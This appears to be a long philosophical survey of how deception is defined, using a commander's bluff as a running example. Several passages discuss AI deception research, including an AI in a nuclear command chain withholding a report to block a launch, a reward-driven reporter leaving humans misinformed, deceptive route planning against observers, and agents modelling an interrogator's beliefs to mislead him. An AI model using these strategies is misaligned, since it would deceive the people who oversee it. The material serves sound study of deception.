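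The broad sense covers too much. A red lamp causes people to believe that a white wall is red, and a slip in arithmetic causes the person who made it to believe a wrong total. Few people would call either one deception except as a figure of speech. More seriously, Mele's sense groups Ana with the commander who lit fires for warmth and had never heard of Bo. If "deceive" covers both, we need another word to mark the difference between them, and the dispute becomes one about vocabulary. Mele seems right that the word has this sense, but that doesn't make it the sense worth analysing.

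A more ambitious proposal, made by Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte in 2018, replaces intention with function. They suggested that something is deceptive if its function is to mislead and it does mislead. They were mainly concerned with biology, where intention is of little use. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the answering flashes of *Photinus* females, and when a *Photinus* male comes down to mate, they eat him. A *Photuris* female presumably has no view about what the male believes. But her flashing misleads males, and it persists in her species because misleading them has helped females get food, which makes misleading its function.

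Others have since extended the functional account to people. Women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna drops to enlarge their pupils, because large pupils were thought beautiful. Modern research suggests that pupils widen when people look at someone who arouses them, so the drops may have worked by giving a false impression of interest. The women knew that the drops made them look more attractive, but not why. On the functional account, they were deceptive but not deceitful, because being deceitful requires an intention to mislead.

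The same thing could happen with forts. Suppose commanders in Ana's province light extra fires every winter because their predecessors did, and all of them think it is good for the guards' lungs, but the custom has survived because enemies attacked the forts that dropped it. No commander intends to mislead anyone, but it would be strange to call the misled armies victims of an accident. The best argument for the functional account is that it can explain why enemies keep making the same mistake while still excluding real accidents. It counts a monkey that gives a leopard alarm to drive off a rival as deceptive, but not a monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard, or Mele with his keys.

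The account has more trouble with a new trick. Functions of this kind come from history, and Ana may have first thought of lighting extra fires that afternoon. Her fires would then have no history of misleading anyone, and so no function of misleading, even though this is a clear case of deception. A defender can reply that her intention gives the fires their function, as an inventor's plan gives a function to a new tool. But that makes the account depend on intention again in the central case. A defender can also reply that misleading enemies in general has a long and successful history, but then whether Ana deceived Bo depends on how broadly one describes what she did.

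Another objection is that the human examples are circular, since the belladonna users count as deceivers only if the functional account is right. The usual answer is that rival theories of animal deception also count them as deceivers. One requires that the sender regularly benefit from the misleading signal, and another that the signal exploit a response that normally serves the receiver well. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because all these theories were built for creatures that may have no intentions, and so won't persuade someone who thinks intention makes human deception different.

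The AI safety researcher Abram Demski explains lying using a theory of meaning. In *Teleosemantics!*, he argues that a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. A map is about its territory, and not the reverse, because the mapmaker chooses the lines to fit the land. An honest speaker likewise chooses words to fit the facts, but a speaker can also choose words to produce a particular belief in the audience. Demski says that lying is, "more or less", optimising for the audience to hold a belief that differs from the speaker's own.

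The proposal is appealing because it puts the fault in what the speaker selects for, so Mary's true answer is as suspect as a false one would be. It also doesn't require inner speech or an explicit decision to deceive. If a system adjusts its messages until they have a certain effect, we can at least ask whether that effect is accuracy or a particular belief. The proposal fits Ana's case rather well, since she chose the number of fires to suit the belief she wanted Bo to have.

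For the same reason, it isn't a good definition of lying. Ana made no statement and Mary made a true one, so neither lied, while the frightened witness may have lied without optimising for anyone's belief. It fits the attempt to deceive better, but it still counts some innocent people as trying to deceive. For example, a physics teacher who believes Einstein's theory but teaches beginners Newton's laws is optimising for a belief that differs from her own.

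Demski himself raises a deeper difficulty, which is that an agent that chooses every statement for its consequences never chooses one for accuracy, so nothing it says has meaning in his sense. He doesn't accept this conclusion, because he thinks agents pursuing consequences can cooperate and adopt accuracy as a stable subgoal, but he would like a more detailed account of how that works. An explanation of lying needs that account too, because words can mislead Bo only if they normally track something.

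### Reading beliefs off behaviour

All of these definitions take it for granted that one can tell what the target and the deceiver believe. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, try to do without looking inside anyone's head. A structural causal game is a diagram of who decides what, what each agent can see when deciding, and how chance and the decisions together produce each agent's utility. In such a game, a signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

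1. S intends to bring about T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

To decide whether S intended an effect, they use an early version of the previous section's test, which asks whether S would have acted differently if the effect had been guaranteed. Their test for belief is also behavioural. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true, and would have acted differently had it known φ was false.

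Their main example is similar to the fort. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this before choosing whether to attack. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. S gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak.

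In one equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone), S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because T would then attack. Both types of S defend, so T learns nothing from seeing S defend, and its credence that S is strong stays at 0.9. On average, T then gets 0.9 by leaving S alone and 0.1 by attacking.

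When S is weak and defends, it deceives T, because all three conditions of the definition hold. First, T falsely believes that S is strong: it leaves S alone, as it would if it knew that S was strong, but it would have attacked if it had known that S was weak. Second, the intention condition holds because S defends in order to prevent the attack. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and get 3 instead of 2. Third, S defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the test it doesn't believe that it is strong.

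The verdict seems right, but the last step reaches it in an odd way. S knows its own type, yet on the other nine days in ten, when it is strong, it doesn't believe that it is strong by this test, because it would have defended even if it were weak. An agent that bluffs consistently enough has, by this test, no beliefs about the thing it is bluffing about. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends.

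The result also depends on treating a high credence as a belief. T's 0.9 is the right credence for an agent that knows how S plays, and T accepts that S might be weak. But Bo went from 0.3 to certainty because of Ana's fires. The 2023 definition treats T and Bo alike because both stay away. The 2023 paper acknowledges that a continuous measure might be more precise.

S's signal also doesn't give T a new belief. T thought S was probably strong before the game began, and still does. On the days when S is weak, defending prevents T from finding out. S therefore keeps a false belief in place in the war game, which is deception in Carson's wider sense but not under the traditional wording that the 2023 definition is meant to formalise.

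The definition rightly excludes cases where someone misleads another by accident. Suppose a submarine commander honestly signals the position of a minefield, but noise corrupts the message and the other submarine's crew forms a false belief. The commander meant to influence the crew's decision, but not by giving them a false belief, so this isn't deception. Or suppose a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99 per cent accurate calls a ball in when it was out. He intended the player to accept the call, but he believed it himself, so the third condition isn't met.

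### What the target can see

A year earlier, the same researchers had tried a definition that didn't rely on intention. In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) define an agent S's incentive to deceive a target T by comparing the game with an altered version in which T can see the relevant fact. S has an incentive to signal the fact to T if S has an incentive to influence T's decision and this incentive disappears once T can see the fact. S has an incentive to deceive T about the fact if, in addition, T decides differently than it would have if it had seen the fact.

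It follows that nobody has an incentive to deceive an agent T about a fact that T observes. If T already sees the fact, letting T see it changes nothing, so the original game and the altered one are the same. An incentive can't both exist and be absent in the same game, so there is no incentive to signal the fact, and hence none to deceive T about it.

The result is weaker than it may sound, because "observes" means seeing the true value of the thing itself. Bo observes the fires but not the garrison, so the theorem rules out only that Ana deceives him about the number of fires. People who say they saw something with their own eyes have often seen only a sign of it, and in those cases the theorem doesn't rule out that they were deceived.

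Another theorem is that if S affects T's utility only through T's decision, T does best when S's policy is truthful, because more information can't hurt an agent that is free to ignore it. Suppose the chance of a strong fort is 0.3. If Bo could rely on the fires, he would attack only weak forts and gain 0.7 on average. If Ana always lit many fires and Bo knew it, he would decide from the 0.3 chance alone and gain 0.4 on average. The naive Bo who trusts the fires anyway gets 0. The theorem doesn't apply to the visitor's insincere promise to the dying Mary, because the promise does her good directly by comforting her.

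Under the 2022 definition, a system can also have an incentive to deceive without wanting to mislead. In an example adapted from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, an AI system reports on whether a diamond is still in a vault. It can either give extremely precise coordinates that no human understands or say whether the diamond is there. Its designers reward it only for precision, so it gives the coordinates. The human learns nothing from them, so they have to guess and are right half the time. They would have guessed differently if they had been able to see the diamond, so the system has an incentive to deceive them as a side effect of pursuing precision.

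The system gains nothing from the human's guess. It has an "incentive to influence" the guess only in the technical sense that the guess would have been different under another policy, one that the system has reason to avoid. The 2023 definition gives the opposite answer, which is surely better, since the system would report the coordinates whatever the human was going to guess. The example does show that a system can leave people badly informed because of what its designers reward, even when no person or system is trying to influence what those people believe.

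In a stranger example, an AI system in a nuclear command chain decides whether to pass on an intelligence report that it hasn't read. It wants to prevent a launch, while the human wants to launch only if an attack is coming. If an attack is more likely than not, the human will launch unless the report is reassuring, so the system delivers it. If an attack is less likely than not, the human won't launch without further news, so the system withholds the report. Under the 2022 definition, the system then has an incentive to deceive, although it doesn't know what it is hiding. This combines two of the earlier awkward cases. If an attack is in fact coming, the human keeps a false belief that the report would have corrected, and the system, like Michael with the bridge, has no opinion on whether that belief is true. Ward and colleagues note that a definition based on honesty, meaning that agents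 report what they have observed, would exclude this case.

### Measuring the damage

Another approach doesn't ask what the speaker intended or believed, only what the conversation did to the listener. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, measure deception by regret, which is how much better off the listener would have been acting on the beliefs they had before the speaker said anything. If regret is positive, the speaker was deceptive. If it is negative, the speaker was altruistic, and if it is zero, neutral. (Their printed formula subtracts the other way round, but their explanation makes the intended reading clear.)

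If Bo relied on the 0.3 probability that the fort is strong, he would attack. The fires stop him, so he gets 0. When the fort is weak, attacking would have gained him 1, so his regret is 1. When the fort is strong, attacking would have lost him 1, so his regret is −1 and Ana was altruistic, even if she cared little for him. Over many nights of fires, his average regret is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Regret can apply to beliefs as well as choices. Task regret is what the listener loses by choosing badly, and belief regret is how much less accurate the listener's beliefs become. Measuring regret is more flexible than checking whether each statement is true, because a house seller can't mention everything, and a technically false statement can bring a badly informed buyer closer to the truth.

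To see whether the measure matches ordinary judgment, Abdulhai and colleagues ran a study with 50 users and three kinds of conversation. In the housing scenario, a seller tells a potential buyer about some features of a house, such as the number of bedrooms, and the buyer decides whether to sign up for a showing. The others were a nutritionist advising a patient and two colleagues making small talk. The speaker's moves came from the mathematical model, and a language model turned them into natural text. Each user saw ten random examples of each kind, which makes 1,500 interactions in all, and rated how deceptive the speaker was from 1 to 5. The researchers then computed how closely different measures tracked these ratings, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation:

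| Scenario | Task regret | Belief regret | Both combined | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Two other language models of the time, LLaMa and Google Bard, did worse than GPT-4, with 0.11 and 0.02 on housing.

In the housing scenario, the effect on the buyer's beliefs predicted the ratings about twice as well as the effect on the buyer's choices, and adding choices to beliefs improved the match only from 0.67 to 0.70. This fits the traditional definition, which is about false beliefs and doesn't mention harm. The combined figure also has an advantage, because the researchers used regression to learn how to weigh the two kinds of regret. The result in the nutrition scenario is much weaker. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the ratings were noisy because it was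 unclear what the listener would take from the speaker's words. People may also have been judging something regret doesn't measure, such as whether the nutritionist meant well.

Regret doesn't take into account the speaker's beliefs or intentions. By this measure, Steffi's honest mistake is deceptive because it makes Paul's beliefs worse, and the noise in the submarine's message is deceptive for the same reason. That may be acceptable for flagging possible deception by an AI system that talks to customers, but it is a poor basis for accusing anyone of deception.

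The measure also misses deception that maintains a false belief, because it compares the listener with their earlier self. In the war game, T would have left S alone before seeing anything and leaves S alone afterwards, with a credence of 0.9 both times. Regret is therefore zero, and S counts as neutral even though it deceives T under the 2023 definition. One could instead compare T with a target facing an honest S. A weak S would then have retreated, and T would have attacked and gained 1, so the bluff deprives T of that gain. But this comparison is close to the one in the 2022 definition and has the same drawback, which is that a speaker who gives incomprehensible coordinates without caring how anyone interprets them also counts as a deceiver.

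## Whether a deceptive act succeeds, and whether it is rational

A messenger tells Ana's superiors in the morning that she lit extra fires and that Bo's army has gone home. They may well conclude that she deceived him, but the same message would be true if Bo had never looked at the fort. What she achieved depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Did Bo come to believe, falsely, that the fort is strong?
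2. Did he stay away, which was Ana's further aim?
3. Did he stay away because of the belief she meant to give him?
4. Was lighting the fires rational when she chose to do it?

In each case below, Ana thinks her fort is weak, has a credence of 0.9 that extra fires will keep Bo away, and lights them.

| What happens | 1. False belief | 2. Stays away | 3. Through the intended belief | 4. Rational choice | Ana's payoff |
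|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fires fool Bo and he stays away | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Reinforcements have arrived without Ana's knowledge, so Bo is right that the fort is strong, and he stays away | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Bo is ill, never sees the fires and stays home | No | Yes | No | Yes | 9 |
| Bo sees a bluff, suspects a trap and stays away | No, though he falsely believes in a trap | Yes | No | Yes | 9 |
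| Bo sees through the bluff and attacks | No | No | No | Yes | −1 |

Ana gets 9 in four of the five cases but deceives Bo about the fort's strength in only one of them, so her payoff is a poor guide to whether she deceived him.

Ana's choice is rational in every case because she makes the same choice with the same beliefs. If she reached a credence of 0.9 by ignoring reports that Bo is an expert on watch fires, we can blame her for that credence but not for acting on it.

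Lighting the fires would also have been rational if she had allowed for illness. Let i be the chance that Bo is too ill to attack whatever she does, and let 0.9 be her credence that the fires will work if he is well. Lighting them is worth 10(i + 0.9(1 − i)) − 1, and lighting none is worth 10i. The difference is 9(1 − i) − 1, so she should light them unless i is above 8/9. On the night he turns out to be ill, she would have been 1 better off without the fires, but she had no way of knowing that.

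The reinforcements make Bo's belief true, which does Ana no harm. Her fires even help Bo, since without them he would have attacked a strong fort and lost 1 (assuming that the new soldiers had not yet lit any fires of their own). Pablo Ibbieta, the prisoner in Sartre's *The Wall*, also tries to give someone a false belief that turns out to be true, but this defeats his trick, which works only if his comrade is not in the cemetery. He could not plausibly say, as Ana could, that it didn't matter whether the belief was false.

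### Successes that are not the deceiver's doing

If Bo stays home because he is ill, Ana clearly deserves no credit for his absence. It is less clear whether she deserves credit if he stays away because he suspects a trap, since her fires caused that suspicion.

Philosophers of action know this as the problem of deviant causal chains. According to the causal theory of action, which owes its modern form to Donald Davidson, whether something is an intentional action depends on how it was caused. Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, says the theory requires that a relevant intention cause the event and that the event sufficiently match what the agent had in mind. Both conditions can be met by accident. In Alfred Mele's example, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass of water to distract his commentator, and the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass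 over.

In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man below him on the rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. In another well-known case, a gunman misses his victim, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, follows John Bishop in calling the climber's case basic deviance, because the causal chain goes wrong between the agent's state of mind and the movement, so no action takes place. The gunman's case is nonbasic, because he shot intentionally and the chain went wrong afterwards.

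Either problem could arise in Ana's case. Suppose she decides to light the fires, and the decision unnerves her so much that she drops her torch and sets a row of woodpiles alight. Bo counts many fires, concludes that the fort is strong and leaves. The answers to the first three questions are yes, but she didn't light the fires intentionally, so the fourth question has no intentional act to apply to. Or suppose she lights them as planned and they startle a herd of pigs, which stampedes through Bo's camp and drives him off. She acted intentionally, but the answer to the third question is no.

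The case in which Bo stays away because he suspects a trap falls somewhere between the case of the pigs and one in which Ana's plan works as intended. Jerome Shaffer proposed in 1968 that if an end requires a means, an agent brings about the end intentionally only if they also bring about the means intentionally. Ana's means was Bo's belief that the fort is strong. Bo never formed that belief, so by Shaffer's rule Ana didn't intentionally keep him away.

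Keil objects that events always depart a little from our plans, which leave out most of the detail anyway. If Ana imagined Bo counting the fires, and he instead noticed a glow on the clouds and drew the same conclusion, nobody would deny that she had deceived him. So it matters how she conceived of the means. If she planned for Bo to think the fort strong, it was luck that he feared a trap. If she planned for him to think, for whatever reason, that an attack would go badly, her plan worked. If she expected him to see through the fires and counted on his suspicion, she planned a double bluff, which takes deeper reasoning about what he believes.

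Ana can't decide this afterwards. Keil considers a "stoic" intention, which accepts any route to the goal, however unexpected, and rejects it because it would blur the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. Only attitudes that Ana already had could have caused her to light the fires. But she could adjust her plan during the events. If she learned at midnight that Bo suspected a trap, and she left the gate open to encourage him, she would have worked the surprise into her plan, and Keil wouldn't count the result as deviant.

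The reinforcements are a different sort of surprise. The chain runs exactly as Ana planned, from the fires to Bo's belief to his departure, but her assumption that the fort was weak was wrong. Keil notes that the phrase "deviant causal chain" doesn't strictly fit such cases, and mentions Christoph Lumer's broader term, "deviant realizations of intentions".

Philosophers have tried to say in general which causal chains are the right sort. Alvin Goldman left the details to neurophysiology, but Keil replies that there is no natural line between normal and deviant chains, just as no physical property separates a medicine's effects from its side effects. McDonnell argues in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains* that three well-known examples all violate a proportionality constraint, which says roughly that a cause should include what its effect required and nothing more. *On deviant causal chains*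 (2009) argues that no general criterion is needed. In 2011 Paul knew of no generally accepted solution.

We can probably judge deception without one. The right route must at least pass through the target's belief, which rules out the illness and the pigs. This requirement doesn't settle the trap case, but most people wouldn't decide that case either until they heard what Ana had in mind.

### Whose action misses its goal

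If Ana's goal is to give Bo a false belief, her action achieves that goal on the night when the fires fool Bo, so it is not a case of misintentionality.

Bo is certain that the fort is strong, so he expects to lose 1 by attacking, and staying away is the rational choice. But he came to capture weak forts, and this one is weak, so his own false belief makes his action fail and he misses a gain of 1. Ana depends on his being rational, because she couldn't influence an enemy who chose by coin toss whatever he saw.

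The other nights turn out differently. When reinforcements have arrived, neither action misses, since Bo believes what Ana wanted him to believe and is right to stay away. When he sees through the bluff and attacks, her action misses and his succeeds. When he suspects a trap, both miss, because he doesn't believe what she wanted him to believe and he marches away from a weak fort. Ana is still happy, because her further aim was for him to leave.

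### Do true beliefs make actions succeed?

In 1927 Frank Ramsey discussed a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, and Ramsey suggested that any set of actions useful in exactly those circumstances might be called a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous. In the 1990s J. T. Whyte developed this idea into success semantics, the theory that a belief's content is whatever condition guarantees that the actions it causes will satisfy the believer's desires, so that a true belief is one that gets you what you want when you act on it.

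Success semantics connects a belief with the success of the believer's own actions, so Ana's deception is consistent with the theory even though she gets what she wants because of Bo's false belief. Bo's belief leads him to stay away, which would be the right thing to do if the fort were strong. The fort is weak, so the theory correctly counts his belief as false. Ana relies on her own true beliefs, for instance that Bo counts fires and trusts them.

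A false belief might happen to help Bo, for example by keeping his army off the road to the fort on a night when a flood would have drowned them. This is also consistent with the theory, because his belief didn't guarantee that he would escape a flood.

Ana's belief that her fort is weak is harder for success semantics to explain. Together with her desire to keep Bo away, it leads her to light the fires. But the fires work whenever Bo trusts them, whether or not the fort is weak, as the night of the reinforcements shows, so this action alone can't make the belief one about weakness. According to the theory, the belief's content must also depend on what else it would lead her to do. For example, if she wanted an ally to know the truth, she would tell him that the fort is weak, and that would succeed only if it was. So goals served by other people's false beliefs don't refute success semantics,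 but a deceptive act is much weaker evidence of what the deceiver believes than an honest one. An agent that used a belief only to deceive others would be a real problem for the theory, if such an agent could exist.

Critics more often object that the theory attributes too many beliefs to agents. If true beliefs guarantee success, every failure must come from a false belief. Suppose fog hides Ana's fires. She had allowed for a chance of failure, so it seems strange to insist that she had a false belief. *Ramsey's Principle Re-situated* replies that the beliefs whose joint truth guarantees success are mostly implicit, so an agent need not represent every possible obstacle. On this view, Ana implicitly believed that the night would stay clear. That sounds natural if she never thought about fog, but less so if she thought about it and took the risk. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still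 Unsuccessful*, argues that the revised versions of the theory do not solve its problems.

Credences cause a further difficulty. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) gives the example of Ida, whose credence in some claim is 0.5. She accepts a bet that pays her $500 if the claim is false and costs her nothing otherwise, so her partial belief leads to an action that succeeds if the belief is false. Ana could be in the same position if her credence is 0.8 that Bo will see through the fires and attack. Lighting them still has an expected value of 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1, so she lights them, and she gets what she wants only if what she thinks likely is false. One possible reply is that if she were certain Bo would see through the fires, she would save her wood, which is the right choice if he really would.

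### Wasted wood

Suppose a new quartermaster who doesn't know about Bo arrives at the fort. He sees Ana burning wood along an empty wall and assumes that she wants to keep the guards warm. The fires cost 1 and warm nobody, so he concludes that she is a fool. His calculation is correct for the goal he assumed, but that isn't her goal.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) studies how far behaviour alone can settle such questions. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining what a system does by treating it as having beliefs and goals. In the paper's model, an observer knows a system's entire policy, meaning how it would respond to any sequence of inputs, over any number of trials. The observer then imagines an environment for the system and an event that counts as success. If no other policy would make success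 more likely to happen at least once, the observer may treat the system as believing it is in that environment and as pursuing that success.

Beliefs and goals therefore have to be attributed together. The quartermaster could explain one night's fires by supposing that Ana wants Bo to leave and believes that he counts fires, or that she wants to please a god and believes that the god likes bright forts. Watching her for longer would help, particularly if the extra fires stopped whenever Bo's army marched away. But McGregor and colleagues prove that at least one attribution always fits, and usually many do, which may have little in common. One can even say that any system that doesn't act at random believes it is certain to fail unless it does exactly what it does.

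This is some protection against the quartermaster, because behaviour alone can never prove that Ana is irrational, but it equally protects agents who really are irrational. McGregor and colleagues admit that such trivial attributions will rarely, if ever, explain anything useful, and their framework doesn't yet provide a way to rank attributions. In practice an observer needs outside knowledge, such as that commanders usually worry about armies.

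Beliefs can be misread in the same way. Suppose Ana can't see Bo's camp, but her credence that he has given up and left is 0.9. She keeps feeding the fires as though he were still there, because they matter only if he is. If he has left, she has already succeeded. The quartermaster, who has by now heard about Bo, might infer that she is sure he is still outside.

McGregor and colleagues give an abstract example with the same numbers. An agent has already succeeded with probability 0.9, in which case it would need action A to succeed again. If it hasn't succeeded, it needs action B. It can't tell which is true, but it should choose B, because its choice matters only if it hasn't succeeded yet. They prove that, for an agent without cognitive limits, the observer may always update the attributed beliefs as if the agent had learned that it had not yet succeeded. Their model ignores costs such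 as Ana's wood. Given her payoffs, she should keep the fires going as long as the remaining wood costs her less than 0.1 × 10 = 1, if Bo would attack as soon as they died down.

### Detours

Some deceivers want observers to misjudge their goals. A delivery drone, for instance, might hide its destination from someone who plans to attack it there. *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2022) presents a method for planning routes that mislead observers about the destination.

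Their observer knows the possible destinations, starts with a probability for each, and expects travellers to be fairly efficient. A number α measures how much inefficiency the observer allows for. In a simplified version with two equally likely destinations, the observer's odds for the decoy against the true destination are

e^(d/α),

where d is how much more progress the traveller has made towards the decoy. If d is 2 and α is 1, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so the observer is 88 per cent sure of the wrong destination. If α is 20, the odds are about 1.1 to 1, and the observer has hardly learned anything.

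The planner can deceive by exaggeration or by ambiguity. To exaggerate, it gives each position a penalty of 1 plus the observer's probability for the true destination minus the probability for the likeliest decoy. The penalty is 0 when the observer is certain of the decoy and 2 when the observer is certain of the truth. To be ambiguous, it keeps the destinations' probabilities as equal as possible. It then finds the route with the lowest total penalty among those that reach the true destination with the highest possible probability. A second calculation picks the quickest of the equally deceptive routes, because the traveller might otherwise loiter where the penalty is 0.

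When α is very high, the planner stops trying to deceive and takes the shortest route. An observer who expects people to wander doesn't draw any conclusion from a detour, so a detour can't mislead them. The deception works only on an observer who, like the quartermaster, expects efficiency and explains the apparent waste by supposing a different goal.

Savas and colleagues tested exaggerated routes on people recruited online. In the first study, 320 people each saw part of a route through a grid with obstacles and two possible destinations. They guessed where the traveller was going and rated their confidence. The new method produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest route and twice as often as an earlier method that improves a route by small local changes. Another earlier method, which visits the decoy first, also did well. The printed test statistics imply three methods and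 240 people instead of the four methods and 320 people described, so the exact significance levels are somewhat uncertain.

In the second study, 240 people saw routes with four possible destinations. Visiting the nearest decoy first now did significantly worse than the new method, because that decoy lay on the shortest route anyway. The new method didn't beat the local one on first guesses, but it did when people also named their second most likely destination. People guessed from a single partial route, so the results don't show how well the method would work on someone who had seen the same traveller before.

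In a computer simulation on Manhattan's road network, using real traffic speeds, deception took extra time. When the traveller had to reach its destination within 30 minutes with probability at least 0.8, it took the shortest route. When it was allowed 40 minutes, it headed for the decoy first, and would have seemed lost to someone who knew its true destination.

### Deceiving oneself

Now suppose that Ana can't sleep for worry and would like to believe that her fort is strong. If she deceived herself into believing it, she would be both the deceiver and the target. She would succeed as the deceiver, because she would sleep well, but fail as the target, because she would see no need for extra fires and would wake up to find Bo attacking.

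Ana may not be able to deceive herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes that arise if self-deception works like intentionally deceiving someone else. The static paradox is about her state of mind, since she must consciously believe both that the fort is weak, as the deceiver, and that it is strong, as the target. The dynamic paradox is about the process, since a trick doesn't usually work on someone who knows about it. Ana can't be impressed by the number of fires if she remembers lighting them.

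One reply is that the deceiver and the target can be the same person at different times. An official destroys the records of her crimes and forges innocent ones, expecting to forget that she did so. A year later the forgeries convince her that she was never involved. She never believes at the same time that she was involved and that she wasn't, and by the time the trick works she has forgotten it. But many cases of self-deception involve no such delay. A philosopher can persuade himself that his article is excellent while reading a rejection letter full of accurate criticism.

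Other philosophers divide the mind itself. Davidson needed only a boundary between conflicting attitudes, David Pears proposed a separate centre of agency, and Amélie Rorty went as far as a relatively independent subagent with its own beliefs and desires. A division is appealing because the unwelcome belief seems to help cause the self-deception. Ana wants to believe that the fort is strong because she knows that it is weak, so some part of her must keep track of the truth while hiding it from the rest. Dividing the mind solves the paradoxes, but Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, objects that one part of a person would then be deceiving another part, and the person would not really be deceiving herself.

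Non-intentional accounts of self-deception don't require a plan to deceive. In Mele's version, a person is self-deceived if they acquire a false belief, a motive such as a desire biases how they treat the evidence, this bias causes the belief in a nondeviant way, and their evidence better supports the opposite conclusion. The word "nondeviant" brings back the problem of deviant causation from the wild pigs example. Mele later added that the person consciously thinks there is a significant chance that the belief is false, and wrongly takes their reasoning to be sound. For example, Sid wants Roz to love him. When she refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, he decides that she is playing hard to get. He never has to believe that she doesn't love him, or plan to convince himself that she does, so neither paradox arises.

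Critics ask why people don't believe everything they would like to be true. Mele answers that what they believe depends on how much each kind of error would harm them. Josh loves a certain chocolate and hopes that its maker doesn't exploit farmers. Suppose that wrongly believing the maker guilty would do him 9 units of harm, because he would give up the chocolate, and wrongly believing it innocent would do him 1. Believing it innocent then has the lower expected harm whenever his credence in its innocence is above 0.1. If he takes a job promoting fair trade, and the harm from the second error also rises to 9, the threshold rises to 0.5. He now needs much better evidence to believe the maker innocent, even though his desire hasn't changed. José Luis Bermúdez objects that people don't always deceive themselves, even when doing so has the lower expected harm.

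The same idea may explain why some people deceive themselves into beliefs they don't want. For example, a jealous husband becomes convinced, on hardly any evidence, that his wife is having an affair. If he most fears being made a fool of, wrongly trusting her is worse for him than wrongly suspecting her.

Another objection is that self-deceivers often behave as if they knew the truth. Dr. Androvna, a cancer specialist, believes that she doesn't have cancer, yet she draws up a detailed will and writes unusually affectionate letters. Mele replies that to act this way, she need only think there is a significant chance that she has it. This reply seems to explain the will, but it is less convincing for people whose whole behaviour contradicts what they say. Some philosophers, though, doubt that such people are deceived at all, since they may only be avoiding a thought.

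Krstić's main objection to Mele is that Sid makes a mistake by taking a false belief for a true one, and mistakes aren't deception. In J. L. Austin's example, if I shoot your donkey because I took it for mine, that is a mistake, but if my donkey moves as I fire and I hit yours, that is an accident. Krstić thinks Sid's error is of the first kind, and prefers to extend the functional account of deception to the self. On this account, a person deceives themselves if a desire, emotion or interest leads them to do something whose function is to mislead, and it misleads them. For example, they may notice that blaming the boss for their own failures makes them feel better without realising that it does so by misleading them.

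This avoids both paradoxes, because the person need not intend to deceive anyone. But Krstić also counts Sid as a self-deceiver, arguing that the function of his rationalising is to mislead. Whether Sid merely makes a mistake therefore depends on that function. Krstić calls it fairly uncontroversial that rationalisations are designed to mislead, but Mele could reply that Sid is trying to work out what Roz feels and doing it badly. The function is even less clear when a man ignores the signs that his wife married him for his money, since Krstić concedes that looking away from something unpleasant might just be a response to stress.

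## Agents that reason about each other's beliefs

For most of this story, only Ana has thought about what someone else is thinking. If it occurs to Bo that someone may have lit the fires for him to count, Ana has to consider his suspicion too.

Daniel Dennett, who proposed the intentional stance, also sorted agents by how far they can reason about beliefs and desires. A first-order intentional system has beliefs and desires, but none about beliefs and desires. A second-order system also has beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires, so it can want you to believe something. A third-order system can want you to believe that it wants something, and so on. One of his examples was the vervet monkey's leopard call, which sounds the same whether the monkey simply wants the others to run up a tree, which is first-order, or wants them to believe that there is a leopard, which is second-order.

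Psychologists and logicians usually count changes of perspective instead, which lowers every number by one. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd, 2026) gives the example of Amy, who knows that Ben knows that she knows about a surprise party. Her thought changes perspective twice, from Amy to Ben and back to Amy, so it takes second-order theory of mind. The levels below follow this count, which puts the trusting Bo at level 0 and Ana, who thinks about what he will believe, at level 1.

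### How deep a deceiver has to go

Level 1 seems to be the minimum for deceiving on purpose. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) make it a precondition in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their deceiver, Donald, has a model of what his interrogator, Ivan, believes. He simulates what Ivan would conclude from each possible answer and looks for one that leads to the conclusion Donald wants. Without the model, Donald might still say something that misled Ivan, but he couldn't have chosen it for that reason, so they don't count that as deception.

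Even with a model of Ivan, Donald may decide not to try to deceive him. He calculates his chance of success by multiplying his estimate of Ivan's trust by his confidence in the model. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the result is 0.48. A "reckless" Donald goes ahead because he requires a chance of at least 0.25, while a "cautious" one doesn't because he requires at least 0.75.

An agent can still do a lot of misleading at level 0. A commander might notice that armies leave when many fires are burning, without knowing why. She lights fires to make Bo leave, much as a camper bangs a pan to scare off a bear. She misleads Bo, but her picture of the situation doesn't include his beliefs, so she doesn't intend to give him a false one, just as the commander who lit fires for warmth didn't.

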